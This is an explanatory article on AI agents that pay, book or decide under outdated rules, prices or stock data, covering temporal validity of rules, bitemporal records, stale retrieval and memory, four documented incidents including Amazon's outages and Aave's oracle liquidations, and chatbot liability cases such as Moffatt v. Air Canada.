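# AI agents that act on superseded rules, prices or policies

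## What it means to act on superseded information

An AI agent acts on superseded information when it pays, books, files or decides under a rule, price or policy that was once correct but has since been replaced. The agent may follow its instructions exactly and reason correctly from a genuine document, but the document is out of date.

Suppose an online shoe shop gives customers 30 days to return a purchase. On 20 March it announces a 14-day limit for purchases made from 1 April. Staff update the returns page and the order emails but forget a help-centre article from the previous year that repeats the 30-day rule. The article stays among the documents that the shop's AI customer service agent searches.

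A customer buys boots on 3 April and asks for a refund on 25 April, 22 days later. The agent looks up the order, searches the collection for the returns policy and finds the old article, which allows 30 days. It therefore instructs the payment system to refund €120, emails a return label and closes the request. Every step succeeds, and a supervisor reading the log would find an order number, a quoted policy and a decision that follows from it. The agent handles subsequent late returns the same way until someone happens to compare the refunds with the current returns page.

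A chatbot with the same old article but no access to the payment system would also tell the customer that the window is 30 days. This false statement can do harm, because the customer may post the boots back at their own expense or try to hold the shop to what the chatbot said, which raises a legal question about who bears the loss. But the shop has not yet paid anything, and the return must still go through a clerk or a returns form, either of which may apply the 14-day rule.

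### Agents, tool calls and commitments

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the task is running. Its example, which is similar to the shoe shop, is a customer service agent that retrieves a ticket, looks up the account, drafts a response, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. In the shoe shop, the old article causes the error at the policy check, the step meant to catch mistakes.

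van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, split such a system into the model and a "harness", the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of the state of the task. The split matters for old information, because a newly trained model can sit inside a harness that still feeds it last year's documents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, a product counts as an agent only if it can make substantial changes in its environment through tools, "rather than merely conversing with users". The shop's chatbot fails that test.

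A tool call is a request by the agent to outside software, either to read something or to change something. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the supplier of a tool label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. By default, an unlabelled tool is treated as one that may change or destroy something, and that may do further damage if the same call is repeated. For example, looking up an order is read-only, but issuing a refund changes something, and repeating the call may pay the customer twice. These labels describe only the tool, not whether the agent's reason for calling it is still current.

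A commitment is a step that binds someone or changes a record, such as a payment, a booking or a filing. The authoritative source is the place where the current rule or price is set, such as the shoe shop's returns page. A stale copy is a stored version that no longer matches the authoritative source, like the forgotten article. A company that has never settled which of its documents governs has no authoritative source to check against, even if its documents currently agree.

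Superseded information needs different safeguards from information that was invented or wrong from the start. A language model sometimes invents a policy that no document contains, and asking for the source exposes the invention. A policy can also be wrong from the day somebody wrote it, for instance because a member of staff typed 41 days instead of 14. Rereading the authoritative source won't catch that mistake, because the mistake is in the source. The shop did write the 30-day article and meant what it said, so asking for a source won't reveal that the article is out of date. Only checking its date or rereading the returns page will.

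### Why the latest rule may not be the applicable one

Telling the agent always to use the newest version would have stopped the refund for the boots, but it would also make the agent refuse refunds that customers are owed. Suppose a customer bought sandals on 5 March and asks for a refund on 25 March. The newest returns page, rewritten five days earlier, gives 14 days, so the agent would refuse the refund even though the 14-day rule covers only purchases from 1 April. It would also wrongly refuse a refund for a purchase made on 28 March and returned on 20 April, because the rule is in force by then but doesn't cover that purchase.

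A rule often starts to apply weeks after it is published, on its effective date. According to training slides from the Federal Depository Library Program, final rules of US federal agencies take effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days for major rules. In an emergency, or where the agency has good cause, a rule can take effect on the day it is published.

Even the phrase "effective date" can be misleading. In the Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018), which tells US agencies how to write their rules, it means the day the text of the Code of Federal Regulations changes. People must obey the rule from a separate compliance or applicability date. In one of the handbook's sample entries, a juice regulation takes effect after 90 days, but producers of anything other than apple juice or cider do not have to comply until after 120 days. An agent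 that used only the effective date would apply the rule to orange juice 30 days early.

Rules also end, pause and come back. An agency can postpone an effective date that has not yet arrived, even indefinitely, so a stored date can become out of date. Once the date has passed, the agency must instead "stay" the text, which suspends it. If the agency wants the earlier wording back during the stay, the handbook requires it to print that wording under a different paragraph or section number, so a program that looks up the original number may find the suspended text. Another sample entry stays a transport rule from 15 August to 14 November 2016 and adds a temporary section for the same three months. Because the stay has its own end date, the suspended rule returns without any new document, and an agent that watches only for new publications would miss the change.

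Old rules can still govern old transactions long after being replaced. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is published and in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. In criminal law, by contrast, a more lenient new law may apply to acts committed before it existed.

Language models are bad at choosing which version of a law applies when nobody prompts them to think about it. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the Civil Code of 2021 had replaced several older statutes. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied, in which version. In a typical difficult case, a dispute reaches judgment in 2023 but concerns a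 guarantee from 2016. The score is the share of correct pairs of provision and version among all the provisions that either the model or the court selected. All nine models scored above 0.70 where the new law governed and below 0.25 where the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied.

Lack of knowledge does not explain the gap, since the same models were at least 88% accurate at assigning provisions to the old or the new statute and more than 80% accurate on abstract questions about which law applies when. A short reminder to consider the timing of events, with no rule for choosing a version, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to about 0.11. The study covers one country's civil law, and newer versions of several of the models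 have since come out. Still, without such a reminder, these models tend to apply the new rule even when the facts require the old one, which matters for any workflow that relies on the model to pick the version.

### When a rule holds and when someone recorded it

Database designers addressed this problem decades ago by storing two dates. Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, in *The TSQL2 Data Model*, distinguish valid time, when a fact is true in the world the database describes, from transaction time, when the fact is current in the database. They call a database that keeps both "bitemporal".

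Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, uses a payroll example to explain why records need both the date a fact applied and the date it became known. An employee earns $100 a day, and the company runs its February payroll at that rate. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. On 4 April it learns that this was a mistake and the new rate had been $255 all along. The company may have to account for payments based on either earlier figure, even though the $211 rate was never correct. A complete question about the rate on 25 February must therefore also specify "according to what we knew on which day".

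The shoe shop's policy fits the same layout. Suppose the shop, after complaints, restores the 30-day window on 5 May for everything bought since 1 April.

| Date of the record | Date of purchase | Refund window on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 28 March | 30 days |
| 10 March | 3 April | 30 days |
| 20 March | 28 March | 30 days |
| 20 March | 3 April | 14 days |
| 25 April | 3 April | 14 days |
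| 5 May | 3 April | 30 days |

The forgotten article is in effect the record of 10 March, still in use on 25 April. The refund for the boots was a mistake according to the record of 25 April, but the customer would have been entitled to it anyway under the record of 5 May. In May, an auditor who saw only the current policy would conclude that the agent had done nothing wrong and would leave the old article in place.

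Some memory systems for agents now store both dates. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), an update closes the old version of a memory and opens a new one, and the system keeps both. That design usually sets the valid time to when the agent observed the fact, such as the time of the conversation. An agent that read the shop's announcement on 20 March would store the 14-day rule as valid from 20 March, twelve days too early, unless somebody had designed it to extract the effective date from the text.

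### Where old copies sit

An agent can get an outdated rule, price or policy from the model's training, retrieved documents, its own memory, a tool result from earlier in the task, a human approval given on old terms, or another company's data feed. Correcting one of these sources does not correct the others.

Language models are "frozen snapshots of world knowledge", as van Duijn and colleagues put it, so a model has no built-in information about changes that came after its training data. Sometimes the training data includes a change, but the model still answers with the old fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four models with downloadable parameters on questions about who holds an office, and found cases where the model named a former holder even though the right prompt could get the current one. Putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81%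 of those cases.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model. But the document collection can itself contain superseded versions. Many search systems rank documents by how similar their meaning is to the question, and *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, both versions score almost the same, so the ranking doesn't favour the current one. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, that tracks document versions and answered 90% of a set of version-dependent questions correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

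An agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions may also have the right note and not use it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one of the memory systems supplied the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. *STALE* (2026), a test built from 400 scenarios in which newer information makes an older memory outdated, found a similar gap between recognising that a memory is outdated and applying the updated one. The models it tested were also highly susceptible to questions that assumed the old fact was still true. A customer who writes "I'm still within my 30 days" after that limit has changed is making the same kind of assumption.

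Information can also go stale within a single task. An agent may read a price, spend an hour comparing options and then pay without checking the price again. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measured a related problem by changing some of the commands in an environment and counting how often agents kept calling the old ones. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task, compared with 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outdated prices are probably harder to notice, because a command that has stopped working can fail visibly, while an old price in the agent's notes looks the same as a current one.

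Human approval can also become outdated. A manager at the shoe shop might approve a batch of returns on 31 March under the 30-day rule, and the agent might apply that approval to April purchases. The approval is genuine, but the terms it was based on have changed. Asking the manager again helps only if the manager checks the details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The experiment used an annotation task, so it is only indirect evidence about approvals, but a manager with forty refunds to confirm is in a similar position.

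Data from other companies is the hardest to inspect. If a marketplace still lists a shop's boots with the old 30-day return terms, an agent buying for a customer will get those terms even if it downloaded the listing a second ago. The agent can't tell from the download time when the marketplace last copied the terms, and the shop may not be able to correct them directly.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

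*How are AI agents used?* (2026) illustrates the step from answer to action with investing, where a language model can describe a trading strategy and an agent can carry out the trades. The same mistaken belief may lie behind a bad description and a bad trade, but an agent may complete the trade before anyone has a chance to stop it.

A wrong answer normally reaches a reader who may doubt it, check it or ignore it, but a wrong action can take effect without anyone reviewing it. The customer with the boots, for example, has no reason to question a refund that arrives on time. The law blog Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report, notes that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

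The action also changes records that other people and programs rely on. After the refund, the shop's accounts show a valid return, the stock system lists a pair of boots as due back, and the request is marked as resolved under the returns policy. If the agent keeps notes on past cases, it can treat the mistaken refund as a precedent and repeat the mistake even after the old article is removed.

A chatbot will also give the same wrong window to everyone who asks, but each misstatement costs the shop money only if a customer acts on it and a clerk or a form lets the return through. The agent pays every request that qualifies under the old rule. A team of human clerks would probably have remembered that rule unevenly, and their disagreements might have alerted someone. An agent working from one article pays all the late returns alike, and that consistency makes the process appear to be working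 properly.

Some of the cost falls on people who took no part in the exchange. If the shop sells on behalf of small shoemakers, the refund may come out of a shoemaker's next payment. Deleting an entry is not enough to undo it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that a rollback requires a defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken an irreversible step. By the time the shop finds the article, the customer may have spent the €120 and the shoemaker may have been short of money for a month.

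## What happened in four documented cases

The shoe shop's mistake is easy to trace because the example includes every date and document. Companies seldom publish that much about a real failure. The four cases below are from late 2025 and early 2026. Three involve online shopping, and their public accounts leave out something important, such as the date of the error or the contents of the old page. The fourth happened on a public blockchain, where outsiders could read the transactions, so its figures are far more complete.

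### Amazon's retail site and the outdated wiki

Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not reach the checkout, their account details or product prices for six hours.

In a public statement, Amazon attributed one of the incidents to an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say what the wiki page covered or what had changed since it was written. "Inferred" could mean that the page contained an instruction that used to be right, or that the tool drew a wrong conclusion from a page that was merely old. Updating the wiki would fix the first fault but not necessarily the second.

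The engineer carried out the step that caused trouble, acting on the tool's advice. Roytburg quotes Amazon as calling the tool "an agent", while the company's statement calls it "an AI tool", but the engineer's role is the same under either description. The incident is therefore closer to the shoe shop's chatbot than to its refund agent, except that the engineer had access to systems that serve millions of shoppers.

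Amazon gave no figure for the damage. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout during an incident on 2 March. The incident led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces, and Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, helped trigger it, according to the same documents.

None of the accounts links the outdated wiki page to the outage of 2 March, but the link is a reasonable inference. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and the documents connect Q to the incident of 2 March. If both statements are accurate and cover the same set of incidents, the wiki advice must have contributed to that outage. However, Amazon gives no date for the wiki incident, NDTV doesn't mention a wiki, and Roytburg's headline connects the wiki to the crashes, but the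 article doesn't specify which crash. The 120,000 lost orders are therefore only a possible result of the outdated page.

The outage of 5 March was over fifty times larger, with 6.3 million lost orders. According to the internal documents, the cause was a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Nothing in these accounts links the outage to the wiki, so adding its losses to the wiki incident would be a mistake.

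Amazon says it reviewed the outages at a routine weekly operations meeting. It has not explained how anyone traced the bad advice to a particular source. Either the tool must have kept a record of what it had read, or the engineer must have remembered where the advice came from.

The main dispute is over how much AI contributed. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, that its systems let an engineer's error spread further than they should have, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. It reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had acknowledged in a note that safeguards around generative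 AI were not yet fully established.

Much of this is compatible. Advice from an old wiki page is not AI-written code, so Amazon can be right about the code even though the wiki incident involved an AI tool. The phrase "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon says the engineer was following a tool's bad advice. Amazon seems to mean that an engineer who read the page unaided could have made the same error, and that better containment would have limited its effects. Both points are fair, but a person who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, while a tool's advice may not include a date.

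The accounts of what Amazon did next also differ. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be true if the reset applied to all changes on those systems, whether written by a person or an AI tool.

Incident databases can omit the part that outdated information played. The summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, which is labelled "AI generated", attributes the outages to AI-assisted code and lists Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the services affected. Amazon denies both claims. The entry doesn't mention the wiki, so anyone using such a database to count cases involving outdated information would miss this one.

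### Buy for Me and the sold-out stationery

Buy for Me is a feature of Amazon's shopping app that buys goods from other companies' websites. As Amazon described it at launch, a customer taps an item and confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. An agent, using Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude models, then completes the purchase on the brand's own site with the customer's details. The customer therefore decides to buy based on what Amazon displays, before the agent places the order.

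In this case, the stock had changed. Angie Chua, who runs the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in California, had sold out of some products and withdrawn others. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that her shop still received orders for these products, and that she cancelled several and refunded the buyers. Morton quotes her in *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* as saying that some of the products were "fully deleted from the back end".

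The surviving copy was apparently Amazon's own listing. Amazon takes descriptions, images, prices and ratings from merchants' sites and says that it refreshes them "regularly", which could mean every few minutes or every few days. The interval hardly matters for a product with hundreds in stock, but a small stationery shop may have only three of an item and can sell out in a morning, leaving the listing out of date.

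Chua's account is hard to reconcile with Amazon's. According to GeekWire, Amazon's system checks the brand's website to confirm that the item is in stock and the price is accurate. If that check ran immediately before each purchase and worked, an order for a deleted product should have failed. Perhaps the check ran earlier, when Amazon built or refreshed the listing, or read a page that the shop's software still served after Chua had taken the product off sale. Some shop software also lets merchants keep taking orders at zero stock, so the shop's site may have listed the item as available. That last possibility deserves some weight, because the agent checks out on the merchant's site, which must have accepted the order in some form. Logs from Amazon and the shop would show what happened.

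Nobody has published a total for the losses. Chua reported at least several orders for unavailable goods. She had to cancel and refund each one, and the disappointed customers may have blamed her shop. The larger numbers in the coverage concern sellers' consent rather than unavailable goods. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. Amanda Stewart of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids received about 16 Buy for Me orders, but she complained that she had never agreed to sell through Amazon.

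Some of the other errors did not involve old information. One listing for a vinyl sticker showed trousers, which Chua has never sold, so the picture was wrong from the start. Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, used the feature to buy an item from the password-protected wholesale section of her own site, which is a failure of access control. The evidence that the agent acted on superseded stock data comes mostly from Chua, though other brands lent some support by telling reporters about sold-out listings.

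Chua found the problem in late December 2025, when she noticed unusual orders from email addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes another stationery seller, Sarah Burzio, who saw the same kind of address during the holiday season. She welcomed the orders and didn't worry about them until people started complaining. Several other merchants learned of the feature only from a video Chua posted on Instagram on 28 December.

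Removing the products took several days, according to PaymentsJournal's *Retailers Fight Back Against Amazon’s AI Shopping Program*. After Amazon told Chua the listings were down, she still found incomplete "shell" listings with jumbled titles built from her old product descriptions. She had corrected her own site long before, but all she could do about the copies was send an email and wait.

Amazon said in November 2025 that the number of products available through the feature had risen from 65,000 to more than 500,000, and in a 2026 announcement it put the number at tens of millions. With that later announcement, Amazon also began accepting product feeds from outside suppliers such as Feedonomics, which it says synchronise prices and stock in real time. For merchants who connect a feed, listings should match current prices and stock more closely, but this doesn't help a shop owner who,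 like Chua at the time, doesn't know that Amazon is listing her goods.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI also tried to bring other companies' checkouts into ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which launched in September 2025 with Etsy among the first merchants. Buyers confirmed the shipping details and paid the merchant inside ChatGPT, and the merchant handled delivery and returns. In March 2026 OpenAI gave up most of the attempt and moved purchases to merchants' own apps within ChatGPT or to their websites.

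The changing information was again stock. In *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, the market research firm Forrester calls inventory management "disastrously absent from the plan". Chatbot operators either copied product data from merchants' websites or received it in a feed from commerce software such as Shopify. Either way, the chatbot usually had only a list of what the site was offering for sale, with no stock set aside for buyers who came through the chat. As a result, Forrester says, chatbots displayed out-of-stock items and exclusive products that merchants had never meant to sell there. Only the out-of-stock items are a problem of old information.

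Neither Forrester nor Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) identifies an order that went wrong because of an old price or stock level. The recorded losses are weak sales and an abandoned design. The agent also had little autonomy, since a person confirmed every purchase. Forrester says that "agentic" processes, strictly speaking, require more autonomy than these had.

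Low use is the better-documented reason for the retreat. Etsy made millions of items available but did not see a large volume of sales. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that the share of shoppers who went on to buy was three times lower for products sold inside the chatbot than for those that required clicking through to Walmart. He attributed this to customers' fear of receiving five separate boxes when they wanted one delivery. In a March 2026 Forrester survey, regular users of such chatbots in the US, the UK and Canada said they used them least for completing purchases.

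There were also few merchants. The news site The Information reported that only a dozen Shopify merchants were live with the feature. Shopify told Forrester that the number was closer to 30, out of the millions of shops that use its software. OpenAI's own explanation, in a blog post on 24 March, was that the first version had not offered enough flexibility.

How much the stale stock data contributed is unknown. Walmart's comparison is the closest thing to a test because the same retailer sold through both routes, but the products and shoppers may have differed, and Danker gave no breakdown of causes. One retail executive had told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the feature would need real-time inventory tracking, and also wanted coupons, promotions, customer data, loyalty schemes and store pick-up. Inventory was therefore one of many gaps, and most shoppers who stayed away had probably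 never encountered an out-of-stock listing.

We can learn more about outdated information from the designs that replaced checkout in ChatGPT than from its failure. Instacart's app in ChatGPT sends the buyer to Instacart's website to pay, and the company says this lets it provide real-time inventory and prices. Paying on the site that holds the current stock record shortens the check-to-action gap, the time between reading a value and acting on it. But several retailers also wanted control of the customer and the chance to show other products, so they might well have taken checkout back even if the data in ChatGPT had been perfect.

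### Aave's half-updated price limit

The best-documented loss of the four came from a system's attempt to replace old information. Aave is a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral's value falls too close to the value of the debt, outsiders called liquidators may repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The prices come from an "oracle", a program that supplies outside data to the blockchain.

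The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that accumulates interest, so that each one is worth slightly more of a base token called stETH every week. Someone who could fake a sudden jump in that exchange rate could borrow more than the collateral was worth. Aave's oracle therefore limits the rate with a cap:

cap = stored ratio + growth allowance per second × (time now − stored timestamp)

The stored ratio and timestamp are meant to record the rate at a single moment. The cap rises steadily from that point and has no effect as long as the real rate stays below it.

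Most of the figures come from the *Post-Mortem* by Chaos Labs, the firm that managed risk for Aave. The ratio in the contract was 1.1572, and Chaos Labs added in a later reply that nobody had updated it for over a year. On 10 March 2026, the firm's new automated Risk Agent sent its first update, which was supposed to store the ratio from seven days earlier, 1.2282, and its timestamp. But the contract allows the ratio to rise by at most 3% every three days and has no equivalent limit on the timestamp, so the timestamp updated fully while the ratio rose only about half as far as intended.

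| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise needed in the stored ratio | 1.2282 ÷ 1.1572 − 1 | 6.1% |
| Highest ratio the contract would accept | 1.1572 × 1.03 | 1.1919 |
| Cap after seven days' growth allowance | 1.1919 + about 0.0020 | 1.1939 |
| Real rate that day | 1.2282 plus a week's growth of 0.06% to 0.08% | about 1.229 |
| Shortfall | 1 − 1.1939 ÷ 1.229 | about 2.86% |

Chaos Labs reports that the cap was now 2.855% below the real rate. The oracle therefore returned the cap instead of the real rate, and wstETH on the two affected markets instantly appeared to lose almost 3% of its value.

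The old pair of values had been harmless because the ratio was more than a year old and its timestamp was equally old, so the cap allowed for more than a year of growth. At roughly the pace in the table, a year adds about 0.10, which puts the cap near 1.257, comfortably above the real rate. The new pair in effect dated a ratio of 1.1919 stETH per wstETH to a week before the update. At the token's recent rate of growth, the ratio would have been at that level between nine months and a year before the update. In database terms, the update attached the wrong valid time to the ratio.

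Waiting would not have fixed the pair quickly. A second 3% step three days later would have raised the ratio to 1.2277, still just short of the target, and a third could not have been made until day six. The agent would have needed to pair 1.1919 with a timestamp more than four months old for the cap to exceed the real rate on the first day.

A drop of less than 3% was enough to cause liquidations because some borrowers had left themselves almost no margin. Aave expresses this margin as a "health factor", and liquidators may act when it falls below 1. The update pushed accounts with a health factor below 1.0288 under that limit, so an account at 1.02 fell to about 0.99. Liquidators took roughly 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) puts the value at about $26 million.

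Most of the collateral that liquidators took went to pay off genuine debts, so the borrowers lost far less than $26 million. Their loss was the liquidators' profit, about 499 ETH by Chaos Labs' count. About 382 ETH of that came from buying collateral at the false price, and most of the rest came from the bonus that Aave pays liquidators. *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by a second risk firm, LlamaRisk, puts the borrowers' loss at about $1.03 million, which agrees with 499 ETH at that day's price. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH through refunds, and its treasury was to cover the rest.

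LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, but too late to stop them. According to its timeline, the update took effect at about 11:46 UTC, and all 47 liquidations were over by 11:48. Chaos Labs had paused further updates by 13:13, and the correct price returned shortly before 16:00. No human supervisor could have intervened within two minutes, so any effective safeguard had to run before the update.

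As a simple safeguard, the software could have computed the resulting cap and compared it with the current rate before sending the two values. It would have stopped, because the cap of 1.1939 was below the rate of 1.229. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, posted in reply to Chaos Labs, points out that either this comparison or a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault, because the contract's 3% limit was fixed and known. Chaos Labs has since said that it is adding such a comparison, with a margin for expected growth.

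The check has to run before the update because the contract can't refuse every cap below the market rate. A cap below the reported rate protects Aave when someone manipulates that rate upwards. Forum members proposed pausing liquidations automatically whenever the price drops oddly, and Chaos Labs doubted the idea for a similar reason, although it was discussing other safeguards within the contract.

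The two firms disagree about what went wrong. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator, but called the failure an edge case that arose because the stored ratio was unusually old, and denied that the risk oracle's design was at fault. LlamaRisk blamed Chaos Labs' software for producing an update that didn't fit the contract's known limits. LlamaRisk's position seems stronger, because the agent's purpose was to update old values, and that matters most when a value is very old. Outsiders can't fully check this because the agent's code isn't public.

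This was also the most autonomous of the four systems. Aave's governance process had authorised the agent about two hours earlier, and neither firm describes a person approving the individual update. Although its name includes the word "agent", the system is probably conventional automation, because neither firm mentions a language model and Chaos Labs describes simulations and rule-based tests.

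### What the cases have in common

None of the four cases involves a filing, let alone one made by a fully autonomous agent under a replaced rule. In Buy for Me, a language model completed the transaction after a customer had confirmed the order. At Aave, software acted without such a confirmation, but no language model is known to have taken part. The old information was mostly a number or a stock level, and only the Amazon wiki may have contained a superseded rule.

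The shoe shop's error may not be rare, because published incidents will over-represent mistakes that hurt somebody who notices. Chua had unwanted orders to cancel, and Aave's borrowers could see their collateral disappear on a public ledger, but the customer with the boots had no such reason to speak up. Published incidents therefore can't show how often agents apply old rules in someone's favour.

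| | Amazon wiki | Buy for Me | Instant Checkout | Aave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What had changed** | Not disclosed | Products sold out or withdrawn | Stock levels | Exchange rate, up 6.1% |
| **Old copy** | Internal wiki | Probably Amazon's listings | Copied or supplied product data | Stored ratio, over a year old |
| **Who or what acted** | Engineer, on an AI tool's advice | Agent, after the customer confirmed | Buyer, inside ChatGPT | Automated risk agent, not known to use a language model |
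| **Loss** | No figure tied to the wiki | Several cancelled and refunded orders | No wrong order documented | About 499 ETH, or $1.03 million |
| **How it came to light** | Not disclosed; Amazon reviewed it at a weekly meeting | Shop owner noticed odd email addresses | Merchants and analysts described poor stock data | Second risk firm saw the liquidations within minutes |
| **Main dispute** | Whether AI was a cause, and which outage it was | Whether stock checks ran and worked | How much stock data mattered beside low use | Edge case or faulty update software |

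## Who bears the loss and what can be undone

The cost of a mistaken action depends on how often the agent repeats it before somebody notices, what each repetition loses, how much of the money the company can get back, and what getting it back costs. As a rough sum:

net loss = number of actions × loss per action × (1 − share recovered) + cost of recovery

Suppose a wholesaler's agent adds a €6 delivery charge to every order. That used to match the carrier's price, but the carrier now charges €9.50, so the wholesaler loses €3.50 on each order. The wholesaler handles 400 orders a day, and nobody notices the error for 45 days. A fifth of the orders came from trade customers whose contracts allow the wholesaler to correct their invoices, at a cost of €1 per invoice.

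The same agent renews a €40,000 software licence for a project that management has cancelled. The finance director spots the payment the next morning, and the supplier refunds three-quarters of it after correspondence that costs €500 in staff time.

| | Old delivery charge | Licence for a cancelled project |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions before discovery** | 18,000 | 1 |
| **Loss per action** | €3.50 | €40,000 |
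| **Loss before recovery** | €63,000 | €40,000 |
| **Share recovered** | 20% | 75% |
| **Loss after recovery** | €50,400 | €10,000 |
| **Cost of recovery** | €3,600 | €500 |
| **Net loss** | €54,000 | €10,500 |

The delivery charge costs about five times as much as the licence, mostly because €3.50 is harder to spot in the accounts than a €40,000 payment, so the error went unnoticed for longer. Each day of the delivery error adds €1,200 to the net loss, which overtakes the loss on the licence on the ninth day. Small amounts are also harder to recover. If correcting an invoice cost €4 instead of €1, the wholesaler would lose less by correcting none of them.

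The total loss doesn't show who bears it. If a third of the orders came from independent sellers on the wholesaler's platform, and the wholesaler deducted the carrier's real price from their earnings, €21,000 of the initial loss would fall on people who had never dealt with the agent. A seller with 600 orders would lose €2,100. Passing the loss to sellers doesn't change the total unless it causes further costs, such as overdraft fees, so an assessment should separately record the number of outsiders who lost money and the largest individual loss.

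Recovery also depends on the law. A company may be technically able to reverse a transaction but have no legal right to do so. It may also owe compensation even when there is no transaction to reverse.

### A wrong statement by a chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

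The chatbot had misstated Air Canada's policy. Nothing in the decision suggests that the airline had ever allowed claims after travel, so this was not a case of superseded information. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which traces companies' legal exposure for chatbots to this ruling, calls the policy "fabricated". That is probably right, but Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so nobody established where the wording came from.

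Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

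This reasoning doesn't depend on why the statement was wrong, so it would probably also cover a help page that a company had forgotten to update. But the customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. A shopper who read an old returns policy only after buying could not claim to have bought because of it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada might have done better if it had produced the contract terms it tried to rely on.

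### Trades at 250 times the market rate

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a company had no right to reverse its computer's transactions, even though it had done so within a day. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the market-making orders on it, using a program that read prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program to match. The program lost its outside price data and stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

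Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran down. The exchange's software then calculated from the few prices left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers were charged about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

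Quoine's main defence was that the customers had mistakenly believed they would trade near the market price. Singapore law allows a contract to be cancelled for one side's mistake only if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known of it and also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at either firm had reviewed the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

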